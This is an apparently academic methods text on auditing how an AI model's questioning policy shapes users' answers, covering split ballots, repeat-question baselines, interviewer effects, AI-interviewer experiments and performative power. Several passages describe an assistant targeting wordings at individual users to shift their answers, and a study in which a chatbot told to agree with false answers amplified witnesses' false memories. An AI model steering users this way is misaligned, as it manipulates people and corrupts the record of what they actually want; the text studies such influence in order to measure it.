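The split ballot only sets limits on $s$. At most 46% of people can say "act on its own" to both forms, because only 46% say it to form B, and at that limit the affected share is 8%. The value of $s$ can also be as low as zero, because 54% and 46% add up to exactly 100%, so the two groups need not overlap, and if they don't, everyone's answer depends on the form.

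| "Act on its own" to both | Only to A | Only to B | To neither | Net effect | Affected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 8% | 0% | 46% | 8 points | 8% |
| 30% | 24% | 16% | 30% | 8 points | 40% |
| 0% | 54% | 46% | 0% | 8 points | 100% |

For any two percentages $p$ and $q$, the same reasoning gives

$$|p - q| \;\le\; \text{affected share} \;\le\; \min(p + q,\; 2 - p - q).$$

The upper limit falls when both forms produce lopsided answers. If 90% choose an option on one form and 82% choose it on the other, the affected share lies between 8% and 28%. The developers' results are the least informative kind because their two percentages add up to 100%.

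A net effect of zero does not show how many individual answers depend on the method of asking. Armstrong and colleagues describe one child's uncertainty with an example in which each parent decides between "banker" and "doctor" by a separate coin flip. Their paper does not apply this to a population, but the example can be extended to 100 such families. Both parents say "banker" in 25, both say "doctor" in 25, only the mother says "banker" in 25, and only the father does in the other 25. A split ballot would find no net effect, because 50 children would hear "banker" whether all of them asked their mothers or all asked their fathers. Yet the parents disagree in 50 families, and those children would get a different career by asking the other parent.

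A split ballot that sent children at random to their mothers or fathers would find no difference, however many families took part. Both groups would record 50% "banker" whether the two parents in each family always agreed or always disagreed. A split ballot can therefore miss a process that is influenceable without being riggable. This is a risk because a learner may find out more about each case before it asks. If every child knew which parent was more likely to say "banker" and asked that one, 75 of the 100 would become bankers. Similarly, an assistant that worked out which wording made each user more likely to give a particular answer could shift the overall result, even if the two wordings had identical averages.

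### Both forms to each person

The developers can narrow the bounds by giving the same people both forms, some time apart and in random order, and counting how many give different answers. But people also change their answers when the wording stays the same, as when the annotator gave one stock greeting three different scores. The developers therefore need a baseline from other randomly chosen users who get the same form twice, with the same gap.

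Suppose 2,000 users take part, with 500 in each of four groups: A then B, B then A, A twice, and B twice. Of the 1,000 who see both forms, 320 change their answer, compared with 120 of the 1,000 who see one form twice. The wording then accounts for an extra 20 points of switching, with a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% interval from about 16.5 to 23.5. If the people behind this figure always give one answer to form A and the other to form B, they make up about 20% of users. Since the two directions of switching must add up to 20% and differ by the net effect of 8 points, 14% say "act on its own" only to form A and 6% only to form B.

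The condition about firm switching matters. Let $a_i$ be the probability that user $i$ says "act on its own" when asked form A, and $b_i$ the probability for form B. If a user's two answers are independent given these probabilities, the user answers form A differently on two occasions with probability $2a_i(1-a_i)$. The two forms get different answers with probability $a_i(1-b_i) + b_i(1-a_i)$. Subtracting the average of the two same-form rates from the two-form rate leaves

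$$D_{AB} - \frac{D_{AA} + D_{BB}}{2} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - b_i)^2,$$

where each $D$ is the share of people who change their answer in that comparison. Someone who always says "act on its own" to A and never to B adds a full 1 to the sum. Someone who tosses a coin whatever the form adds 0, which is right, because the wording does nothing to that person. If 24% of users toss a coin each time, half of them will change their answer on any second asking, which would explain the 12% baseline.

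Partial shifts in people's chances of giving an answer add very little to the extra switching. Suppose every user says "act on its own" with probability 0.54 under form A and 0.46 under form B. The wording affects everyone's chances, but the extra switching is only $0.08^2$, or 0.64 of a percentage point. The subtraction therefore gives a minimum for the share of people whose chances the wording changes. If the extra switching is smaller than the net effect by more than sampling error can explain, some of the influence must come from partial shifts, because firm switches cannot produce a net effect larger than the share of people who switch.

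### Memory, carryover and the wish to seem consistent

The formula assumes that the first question doesn't affect the same person's answer to the second, but it may. This effect is called *carryover*. Ana may remember saying "go ahead" to form A and say it again to form B without considering the new wording. She may also repeat her answer after changing her mind, because she doesn't want to look fickle. Or she may see form B first, learn from it that the assistant could check with her, and keep that in mind when she answers form A, which doesn't mention it.

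Randomising the order of the forms reveals some of the carryover from the first question to the second. The first answers are an ordinary split ballot, unaffected by any earlier question, so the developers can compare the second answers with them. If 46% say "act on its own" to form B when it comes first, but 52% do when it follows form A, the earlier question has raised the figure by 6 points. The group that sees form B twice helps show whether form A in particular caused the rise or any earlier question would have. The comparison isn't very sensitive, though. With 1,000 first answers to form B and 500 answers to it after form A, the developers would have at least an 80% chance of detecting carryover only if it were about 7.7 points or more.

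Larger samples would not solve the problem, because this check also compares averages. Suppose 25% of users would say "act on its own" only to form A, 25% only to form B, 25% to both and 25% to neither. Suppose also that everyone repeats their first answer. Each form gets 50%, whether it comes first or second, so the order check shows no difference. Nobody switches, so the developers conclude that the wording affects no one, when it affects half of the users. Averaging the two orders doesn't help either, since people repeat their first answer in both.

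Subtracting the baseline can even make the estimate less accurate. People probably find it easier to recognise a question they have already seen word for word, so memory may suppress switching more in the same-form groups. If memory cut the baseline from 12% to 4% and did not affect the two-form groups, the estimate would rise from 20 to 28 points. If instead half of the people in every group who would have switched stuck to their first answer, the estimate would fall to 10 points. The developers can't tell from the answers alone which of these is happening.

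A longer gap makes people less likely to remember their first answer but gives them more time to change their minds for unrelated reasons, so the baseline groups need the same gap. For annotation work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting repeated items in a different session where possible, or at least 20 items after the original, and waiting one or two weeks in research that needs the highest standard. They suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. A user whom the assistant asks about its independence only once or twice is more likely to remember the answer than an annotator is to remember one rating among 2,000, so the developers should prefer a gap of weeks to one of minutes.

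### Consistency tests on training data

Ghafouri and colleagues propose several tests for the ratings used to train AI systems. In a temporal test, an annotator rates the same item again in the same words. In a framing test, the wording changes but the meaning stays the same, and in an order test, the annotator sees the same two responses with their positions swapped. Each test measures the share of repeated items on which the annotator's answers agree. On a 100-point scale, answers up to 15 points apart can count as agreement.

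They ran the temporal test on PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries talk to language models and rate the replies, and the framing test on PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests were. They define the order test but report no results for it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for a different order effect in PRISM, whose participants had rated the importance of several qualities in an AI's answers, in random order. A question's position changed its average rating by at most 1.4 points, and the overall effect was not significant. These averages don't show how many individual ratings changed.

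The framing test shows that the same person's ratings can differ widely between two wordings even when the averages barely do. Two differently worded requests about how to reverse-engineer an app to find its security flaws had average harm ratings of 48.2 and 49.3, but 22.2% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. For a second pair, about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, and 24.2% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart. For a third pair, harmless questions about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% did.

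These percentages can't be read as the share of answers that changed because of the wording. PluriHarms annotators never rated an identical request twice, so we don't know how much their ratings would have differed with the same wording, and some of the gaps would probably have appeared anyway. A single researcher also decided which requests meant the same thing. One of the two security questions asks how to find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for "detailed steps", and an annotator could reasonably consider the second more harmful.

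PRISM contains repeated items, but its figures are hard to use as a baseline because the rate of inconsistency evidently depends a great deal on which pairs the researchers count. In the main analysis, 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical material (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart. In an appendix that uses 43,933 similar pairs, the figure is 54.9%.

The best-known result in the paper, that leaving out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests, rests on a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues used three language models to sort the requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three models agreed. For each annotator who had rated at least five requests on a theme, they calculated

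$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many randomly chosen ratings by the same annotator}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated requests. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators, which classified each request as harmful or harmless by majority vote, with a rating of 50 as the cutoff. They compared panels drawn from all annotators with panels drawn only from those above or below the median ratio. According to an appendix, 17 requests changed verdict when panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 did when panels came only from the less consistent half. Some requests rated near 50 will change verdict whenever the panel changes, so a randomly chosen half of the annotators would be a useful comparison.

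The ratio compares ratings of different requests, so it doesn't measure whether people contradict themselves. An annotator who carefully distinguishes mild privacy questions from dangerous ones will have a higher ratio than one who gives every privacy question an 80. The more consistent half of the annotators also rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half makes the verdicts stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues regard this as a sign that inconsistency biases the data. The filter could equally be removing people with a more lenient view, and the ratings can't show which half is right.

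Filtering has other limits. Demographic and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency, so developers can't use them to screen for it in advance. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can pass a consistency test without answering the question the developers intended. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the system trained on the remaining ratings.

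A filter also does not cleanly separate firm answers from random ones. In the experiment with 2,000 users, 68% of those who saw both forms gave the same answer twice. If the baseline comes from users who answer at random, half of those users will match by luck, and they account for 12 of the 68 percentage points. More than a sixth of the "consistent" users would then have no settled view.

### Why two answers say little about one person

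The same experiment can estimate how many people the wording affects, but not which people. Between forms, 32% of respondents changed their answer, but 12% of all respondents would have changed it anyway. If Ana is among the 32%, there is roughly a three-in-eight chance that she would have changed her answer regardless of the wording. Estimating one annotator's consistency reliably takes at least 15 to 20 repeated items, according to Ghafouri and colleagues, and the assistant can't reasonably ask Ana the same question that often.

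Chen and colleagues met a similar problem in PRISM. From each participant's ratings, they estimated how much weight that person gave to 12 features of the replies, such as length, lists and refusals. The 1,396 participants had a median of six conversations each. The researchers randomly split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights separately for each half. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.021, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

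In a statistical model fitted to the whole group, participants differed stably in their tastes for several features of AI replies, especially length. The researchers then simulated people with stable differences of the estimated size, gave them the same number of conversations, and got correlations between 0.006 and 0.044. Even when they doubled the differences, the highest correlation was 0.133. Such short histories would therefore produce the low correlation even if people's tastes were stable. By contrast, the reasons participants gave for their choices correlated at 0.55 to 0.76 across the same halves.

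These weights are inferred from many ratings, so they aren't directly comparable to two answers to one question about delegation. The warning still applies to an assistant that builds a profile of each user from a handful of exchanges. If a second set of questions produced a different profile, the cause might be the different wording or too little data. Asking a baseline group the same questions twice would show how much difference to expect from too little data alone.

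### What people who resist the wording can reveal

Sometimes developers have only a split ballot and can't ask anyone twice. Goldin and Reck work out what developers can still learn about preferences in that case in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018; final version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2020). They define a *frame* as a feature of the situation, such as which option is the default, that can affect a person's choice but has no bearing on what the person wants. A *consistent* person makes the same choice under every frame.

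Goldin and Reck's method rests on four assumptions. People's preferences must not depend on the frame, and the frame they see must be unrelated to how they would choose, as it is under random assignment. Consistent people must prefer what they choose. Finally, the frame must push everyone it affects in the same direction, which Goldin and Reck call *frame monotonicity*.

In their example, a company asks customers for permission to use their data. When the default is to refuse, 40% give permission, and when the default is to allow it, 65% do. Under the four assumptions, anyone who goes against the default would have made the same choice under either default. The consistent customers are therefore the 40% who opt in and the 35% who opt out, or 75% in total. Of these, 53% (40 out of 75) prefer to give permission.

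Applying the method to the assistant's forms shows that 46% of users consistently want it to act on its own and another 46% consistently want it to check. The remaining 8% give answers that depend on the wording. Their preferences are unknown, so between 46% and 54% of all users want the assistant to act on its own.

This narrow range depends on frame monotonicity, which could fail in the experiment with 2,000 users. If 14% of users said "act on its own" only to form A and 6% only to form B, the wording would be shifting answers in both directions, and 80% of users would be consistent rather than 92%. Without monotonicity, the share who prefer an option can lie anywhere from $\max(p + q - 1,\, 0)$ to $\min(p + q,\, 1)$. With $p$ = 54% and $q$ = 46%, that range is 0% to 100%. The bounds even allow 80% of users to prefer "act on its own" when only 40% say it to each form. This happens if no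 one says it to both forms and everyone who switches prefers it.

The other assumptions can fail too. If Ana takes "Shall I just take care of things for you?" as a sign that the assistant is competent, the wording may change what she wants, which would violate the first assumption. If users say "go ahead" to both forms out of politeness, their answers will be consistent but won't show what they prefer, which violates the third.

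Goldin and Reck applied the method to an American company that changed its pension plan in 1998. Before the change, new employees had to sign up, and 49.1% did. Afterwards the company enrolled them automatically, and 85.9% stayed in. This implies that 63.2% of employees were consistent and 77.7% of those preferred being in the plan. The four assumptions show only that between 49.1% and 85.9% of all employees preferred it, because the inconsistent employees' preferences might differ from those of the consistent ones.

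When Goldin and Reck grouped employees by pay, age, sex and race, the groups with a larger share of consistent employees also had a stronger preference for enrolling. After adjusting for those characteristics, they estimated that 70.9% of the inconsistent employees preferred to be in the plan. Under a model in which people override the default only when enough is at stake, the estimate was 56.1%.

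The two estimates reflect different reasons why consistent people might not be typical. Education, say, might make people both less sensitive to defaults and more inclined to save. Or people who resist a default may care more about the outcome. The second explanation seems especially relevant to the assistant. A user who manages an elderly parent's money has a strong reason to want to be consulted and will probably say so however the question is worded, while someone with a nearly empty calendar may give whichever answer the wording favors. If the developers looked only at consistent users, they would overrepresent people with a lot at stake.

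Goldin and Reck suggest learning about some of the people who answer inconsistently by changing how easily the frame sways them without changing what they want. In a hypothetical extension of the privacy example, better conditions for deciding raise the share of consistent customers from 75% to 95%, but the share who consistently give permission rises only from 40% to 45%. So of the 20% who have become consistent, a quarter prefer to give permission, compared with 53% of those who were consistent all along. The assistant's developers could try this by giving a random half of the users in each group more time to answer. Explaining how often the assistant makes mistakes wouldn't work, because it could change what users want as well as how carefully they read the question.

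## Randomising whole questioning policies and reusing interview logs

A conversational assistant rarely asks just one question, and its next question usually depends on the last answer. Suppose that whenever a user says "check first", the assistant asks "Even for routine things?", and if the user still wants to be consulted, it asks again in different words. Suppose also that a fifth of the people who hear each follow-up switch to "act on its own".

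If the assistant opens with form A, 54% of users say "act on its own" straight away, 63% have said it after the first follow-up and 71% after the second. If it opens with form B, the figures are 46%, 57% and 65%. An assistant that asked form B once and accepted the answer would therefore record 46%, which is 25 points lower than the complete policy of form A and both follow-ups. Most of that gap comes from the follow-ups. A split ballot on the opening alone would miss their effect, because both groups would be asked them. It would show a difference of about 5 points, and the developers might decide that their wording hardly matters.

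Testing each question separately and adding up the effects won't reliably give the total effect of an adaptive interview. Only people who resisted the first follow-up hear the second, and they may be harder to move than average, or more tired of the subject. To measure the total effect, the developers have to randomise the whole interview.

### Assigning people to policies

The developers write two complete questioning policies, randomly assign each user to one, and use it from the first question to the last. They then compare the two groups' averages, counting each person once, so the split-ballot calculation applies however many questions each person answers. With 1,000 users per policy and results of 71% and 46%, the estimated net effect is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1 points.

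The developers can't tell from this total which part of the policy to fix. If they add a third group that gets form B with the follow-ups, and its result is 65%, they can attribute about 19 of the 25 points to the follow-ups and the rest to the opening.

The groups also need a common outcome measure. One policy might store a yes or no and another a score computed from several questions, and a score based on adaptively chosen questions can be biased even if nobody's answer changed. The developers should therefore compare the stored records, since influence is defined as an effect on those records, and also ask everyone the same closing question. If the records differ between groups but the closing answers don't, that would suggest a selection effect, or a reporting effect that faded once the pressure stopped.

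*Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025) used a common measure of this kind. The researchers divided 90 mock witnesses into three groups. Ten minutes after the event, one group gave a short account to a chatbot, another gave one to a person, and the third gave none. A week later everyone had the same long interview in person, which the researchers scored against a list of 111 details. Witnesses got an average of 57 details right after the chatbot, 52 after the human interviewer and 38 after no first account. The first accounts alone could not have shown this difference, because one group gave none.

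Developers must freeze both policies during the test. If the assistant keeps learning, users who arrive in the last week are questioned under a different policy from those who arrived in the first, and the result describes a mixture of policies. The model must be frozen as well as the instructions. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, had prepared an interviewer based on GPT-4o when OpenAI released GPT-5. In a pre-test with the newer model, the interviewer lost focus and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long, so the researchers went back to GPT-4o. A frozen policy can still include random variation if the rule that produces it stays the same. Wuttke and colleagues' text interviewer, for example, used a fixed rule to vary its wording at random from one conversation to the next.

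Changing the policy between two rounds of interviews is a poor substitute for randomising. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) tested an AI phone interviewer on members of an American survey panel in March 2025, corrected several faults and tested it again in April. Among people who got past the introduction, the share who finished rose from 32% to 73%. But the second round also had different questions, took place on weekdays instead of a weekend, and gave some people a much shorter questionnaire. Among those who got the long one, 57% finished. The corrections may well have helped, but we can't tell from this comparison by how much.

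People also drop out of long conversations. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned American adults to a survey with no follow-ups or to one of two kinds of chatbot follow-up. According to the 2025 preprint, 88 people dropped out of one follow-up group and 43 dropped out of the group without follow-ups, or roughly 13% and 7%, with about 600 completed interviews in each. As in a split ballot, uneven dropout can be mistaken for an effect of the questioning on people's answers. If 1,000 users divide evenly between the assistant's two options and 60 of the cautious ones leave, the share for "act on its own" rises to 53%, though no one has changed an answer. The developers should keep everyone they assigned in the analysis and recalculate the difference under the least favourable assumptions about those who left.

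### What human interviewers have taught survey researchers

Survey organisations had a version of this problem long before chatbots, because two people reading out the same questionnaire can get different answers. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, who ran large sample surveys from the 1930s, divided his samples into random parts, which he called *interpenetrating samples*, and gave each part to a different team of investigators. Random allocation matters because an interviewer who works only in rich districts will collect unusual answers without influencing anyone. If each interviewer gets a random set of respondents, any difference between their results beyond chance must come from the interviewers.

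To put a number on this, write the answer of person $i$ to interviewer $j$ as

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + b_j + e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all interviewers, $b_j$ is the amount by which interviewer $j$ shifts the answers and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. The *intraclass correlation* $r$ is the share of the total variance $\sigma^2$ that comes from the $b_j$. It is also the correlation between the answers of two people who had the same interviewer. If an interviewer questions $m$ people, the individual differences average out but the shift doesn't, so the variance of that interviewer's average is

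$$r\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-r)\sigma^2}{m} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)r\bigr].$$

The first factor on the right is the variance that $m$ independent answers would have. The term in brackets is the factor by which the interviewer inflates it. With $m = 50$ and $r = 0.02$, it is $1 + 49 \times 0.02 = 1.98$. Twenty interviewers with 50 respondents each would therefore collect 1,000 answers, but the estimate would be about as precise as one from 505 independent answers.

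For a yes/no question that divides people evenly, even an $r$ of 0.02 means that the percentages the interviewers would get in the long run have a standard deviation of about 7 points, which is about as large as the difference between forms A and B. With 50 respondents each, chance adds about the same spread again, which is why the variance doubles.

The same method can compare styles of interviewing. Barari and colleagues describe research on *conversational interviewing*, in which the interviewer may explain a question or ask follow-ups instead of reading from a script. One study of questions about income and other topics found that this style improved the answers without adding significantly to the differences between interviewers. However, comparing interviewers would not detect a style that shifted all their results by the same amount.

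If a single AI model questions every user, all the answers share the same $b$, so their average is $\mu + b$ and the data can't separate the two. Dividing the users among twenty copies of the model doesn't help, because the copies will get very similar results. The estimate of $r$ will then be near zero, which looks like excellent consistency. Suppose the model's shift is no larger than that of a typical human interviewer with $r = 0.02$. For 1,000 interviews by one interviewer, the inflation factor is about 21, so the developers learn as much about $\mu$ as they would from 48 independent answers. More interviews can't raise that number above $1/r$, or 50.

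In their first round, Leybzon and colleagues found a small shift of this kind by listening to the calls. When people who had been offered "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal" replied just "liberal", the AI interviewer sometimes recorded "somewhat liberal" without asking which they meant. Comparing copies of the interviewer would not have exposed this, because every copy would tend to do the same.

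Developers can create some variety artificially. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Mic Drop or Data Flop*, a position paper led by a company that builds AI interviewers, point out that such a system can use a different voice for each call, and that this might have effects similar to changing human interviewers. Randomising the voices would measure the effect of the voice. It would leave out whatever the model does in every voice, such as sounding pleased when someone says "go ahead". To estimate the shared shift, the developers need a second policy that doesn't share it, which could be a printed script, a trained person or a model from another company. The comparison gives the difference between the two policies, so the less they have in common, the less it will hide. (A fixed questionnaire for a randomly chosen reference arm is a stricter version of this.)

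### AI interviewers compared with scripts

The largest randomised comparison is in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft. In December 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 2,243 American adults to five groups and asked them about a path to legal status for undocumented immigrants and about higher tariffs. The first group answered only multiple-choice questions. The second also explained each answer in response to a fixed "why?". The third answered the multiple-choice questions and then discussed them with an AI interviewer, the fourth had the discussion first, and the fifth had only the discussion. The researchers repeated the multiple-choice questions near the end so that the first four groups had a common outcome.

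The AI interviewer drew out 0.75 more reasons per person than the fixed surveys on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. Whether the discussion came before or after the multiple-choice question also affected which reasons people gave. For 22% of the 41 reasons counted, the two orders differed by more than the 95% interval allowed, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Supporters of tariffs, for example, were more likely to mention domestic production if they had chosen an answer first, and more likely to mention protecting jobs if they had talked first. An assistant that built profiles from the reasons its users gave would therefore store different profiles under the two policies, even if support for tariffs stayed the same.

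The discussion also affected the answers. Austin and colleagues measured how far each person's answer lay from the middle of the seven-point scale, before the discussion and again later. According to a news release, IDEA at The Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), people who had explained their answers to the AI moved away from the middle by 0.064 points on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs. The release gives no margin of error. The immigration shift is small, equivalent to one person in sixteen moving one point towards an extreme while everyone else stayed put. Averaging the answers could hide it completely, because supporters and opponents move in opposite directions.

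This effect was found for one particular policy. The researchers had told the interviewer to find out whether people were open to counter-arguments. Considering counter-arguments may well make people hold their views more firmly, and a version without that instruction might not polarise anyone. The interviewer also sometimes exceeded its limit of three follow-up questions. A whole-policy experiment is useful for an audit because it tests what the system did with real people, including where it departed from its instructions.

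Barari and colleagues found a different problem with content. Their chatbot, adapted from GPT-3, sorted people's answers into categories as they typed, and in one group it asked them to confirm the category. People confirmed between 92% and 96% of its suggestions, depending on the question, whereas human coders who read the same answers agreed with only 61% to 91%. Coders put 10% to 40% of the answers under "none of the above", a category that fewer than 5% of respondents chose for themselves. Many people apparently accept a summary of their views that is only roughly right. If the assistant asks "So you'd like me to handle this?", it will get many yeses that reveal little about what users want.

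The researchers are somewhat reassured that the category shares in this group correlated strongly with those in the other groups, at 0.75 to 0.88. But correlation is a weak test of influence. If four categories have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% under one policy and 34, 28, 22 and 16% under another, the correlation is exactly 1, even though the most popular category's share is 6 percentage points lower under the second.

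Other studies of AI interviewers measure whether people finish the interview and how they feel about it. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) used a questionnaire on clarity, comfort and convenience. It had no comparison group with human interviewers and, by its own account, supports no claims about how complete or accurate the interviews were. Leybzon and colleagues report that 86% of those who finished their second survey rated it neutral or better, but only 30 people finished. Wuttke and colleagues had 571 Germans discuss migration with an AI by voice, by text or in whichever way they preferred. Those who completed the interview rated it at least as highly as the ordinary survey that followed. All of them had the AI interview, so the experiment can't show whether it changed their answers to that survey.

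Within a single experiment, a way of questioning can influence people's answers while barely changing their satisfaction. In Austin and colleagues' study, including the AI lowered satisfaction by just 0.06 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval that included zero, even though the median time rose from under 7 minutes to as much as 14.5 for the same pay. In Barari and colleagues' experiment, elaboration questions led an extra 2 to 3% of people to drop out at the first question and lowered ratings by less than a twentieth of the scale. Neither result shows whether the assistant's record is accurate, since users may enjoy a conversation that steers them.

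### Witnesses and false memories

In a witness experiment the researchers know what happened, so they can tell which policy produced more accurate answers as well as whether the answers differed. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups then answered the same 25 yes/no questions, five of which contained something false. One of these five questions asked whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

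The first group read the questions in an online form. The second group got them from a chatbot that moved on after each answer. The third group used a chatbot based on a language model, which the researchers had instructed to agree with each answer and reinforce it. When a witness accepted the car, for instance, this chatbot confirmed the detail, elaborated on it and praised the witness's attention. The fourth group, the control, skipped this stage. Everyone then answered a common set of questions about the video, and again a week later.

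| Questioning after the video | False memories straight away (out of 5) | False memories a week later (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Online form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Chatbot that only asked | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot that agreed and reinforced | 1.82 | 1.84 |

At first, the agreeable chatbot produced significantly more false memories than the online form or the other chatbot, which did not differ significantly from each other. Chan and colleagues sometimes describe the agreeable chatbot's 36.4% as a share of users, but it is a share of the false details (1.82 out of five).

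All three questioned groups were asked identical questions, so an audit of the question list could not have told them apart. They differed because of what the chatbot said between the questions. A questioning policy therefore has to include the chatbot's replies, and *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) notes that researchers have studied an AI interviewer's replies less than the answers it collects.

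The number of false memories among people questioned by the agreeable chatbot stayed level for a week, while the control group's nearly doubled. The effect of the questioning, measured as the difference between the two groups, therefore shrank from 1.28 details to 0.82.

The experiment shows what a chatbot can do when its designers instruct it to flatter false answers, which most interviewers don't do. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same research group with 180 participants, tested chatbots that slipped false information into the conversation. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that the misleading chatbots had the largest effect and lowered people's confidence in their accurate memories. The follow-up used a different method, so the exact figures in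 the table still rest on one sample.

Chatbots without such instructions have done better. In Dando and Adam's experiment, witnesses who had first talked to a chatbot were right about 89% of what they said in the later interview, compared with 85% for those who had given no first account. The number of correct details did not differ significantly between the chatbot and the human interviewer, but with 30 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 fewer correct details with the chatbot to 12 more.

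Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, had 78 children aged six to eight watch a video and then answer questions either chosen by a language model and relayed by a human researcher, or asked by an untrained adult. The children gave less false information overall when the model chose the questions, but only because it asked fewer of them; there was no difference per question. A comparison of individual questions would have missed this effect, because it depended on when the interviewer stopped asking, which is part of the questioning policy. A later study, *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026), found that a model's attempts to build rapport could improve children's engagement and recall, but it advises against letting a model run such interviews by itself.

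### The largest shift a questioner could cause

So far the developers have compared policies that somebody wrote down. They might also want to know how far the assistant could move its users' records if it tried. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure for firms that run digital platforms, and it carries over to this case:

$$D(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\bigl[d\bigl(z_i,\, z_i(f)\bigr)\bigr], \qquad P = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} D(f).$$

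$N$ is the number of people and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of actions open to the firm. For each person $i$, $z_i$ is the data as things stand, $z_i(f)$ is the data if the firm took action $f$, and $d$ measures how far apart the two are. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness, so $D(f)$ is the average distance that action $f$ would produce. The supremum, "sup", is the largest average distance that any action would produce, or the limit that the averages approach if no action reaches it.

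For the assistant, let $z_i$ be the record under its present policy, coded 1 or 0, and let the distance be the absolute difference between that record and the one under another policy $f$. If users answer consistently, the average distance for $f$ is the affected share, so performative power is the largest affected share that any available policy could produce. Users who answer at random would add to the distance even between two runs of the same policy, so the developers would have to subtract a baseline, as they did when they asked people twice.

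An outside auditor can estimate performative power without knowing what the firm wants or how its software works. Hardt and colleagues compare a firm that fits its predictions to people as they are with one that also nudges people towards behaviour it can predict or profit from. They prove that performative power limits how much better the second firm can do. If no questioning policy can change the recorded answers much, the assistant has little to gain from steering users instead of learning what they want.

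Each policy the developers test gives a lower bound on $P$, because the share of users affected can't be smaller than the net effect. Forms A and B differed by 8 points, so if B is the present policy, $P$ is at least 8%, allowing for sampling error. Further tests can raise this bound, but finding only small effects can't show that $P$ is small, because an untested policy may have a larger effect. Hardt and colleagues find in a theoretical model that a firm's power grows when it can treat people individually. In the earlier example, 14% of users said "act on its own" only to form A and 6% only to form B. An assistant that could identify these users could give each of them the form that elicits that answer, and so record it from 60% of all users, 14 points more than with form B alone.

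There are far too many possible questioning policies to test them all by experiment. If an assistant asks five yes/no questions, has two wordings for each, and can choose between them based on all the earlier answers, it can follow any of $2^{31}$ rules, or more than two billion. The number is larger still if the assistant writes its own wordings.

### Estimating a policy's effect from old interviews

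The developers can avoid some new experiments if the assistant has been choosing its questions partly at random. Each stored interview then shows what happened under one series of questions, and with suitable weights the developers can use these interviews to estimate the results of a policy that nobody has run.

An example with one question shows how the weights work. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, half already delegate a great deal. Whichever form they get, 80% of these heavy delegators and 20% of the others say "act on its own", so the wording has no effect. But suppose the assistant gave form A to 80% of the heavy delegators and only 20% of the others. Of the 500 people who saw form A, 340 (68%) said "act on its own", compared with 160 (32%) of the 500 who saw form B. The 36-point gap in the raw log comes entirely from which users saw which form.

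*Inverse-probability weighting* removes it by dividing each answer by the user's chance of getting that form. The 320 heavy delegators who answered "act on its own" on form A each had an 80% chance of seeing that form, so they count as 400. The 20 other users who gave that answer each had a 20% chance, so they count as 100. Together they make 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. The same calculation for form B also gives 50%, so the gap disappears.

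For a whole interview, the chances multiply. Let $p$ be the policy that produced the log and $q$ the one the developers want to evaluate. The estimated average record under $q$ is

$$\hat{V}(q) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{q(a_{it} \mid h_{it})}{p(a_{it} \mid h_{it})},$$

where $Y_i$ is the record of person $i$, $a_{it}$ is the question the assistant asked that person at step $t$ and $h_{it}$ is everything it knew at that point. The product compares how likely the series of questions was under the two policies. The chances of the user's own answers don't appear, because they are the same under both policies and cancel out. This assumes that people react to the conversation they actually have, and not to whatever rule lies behind it.

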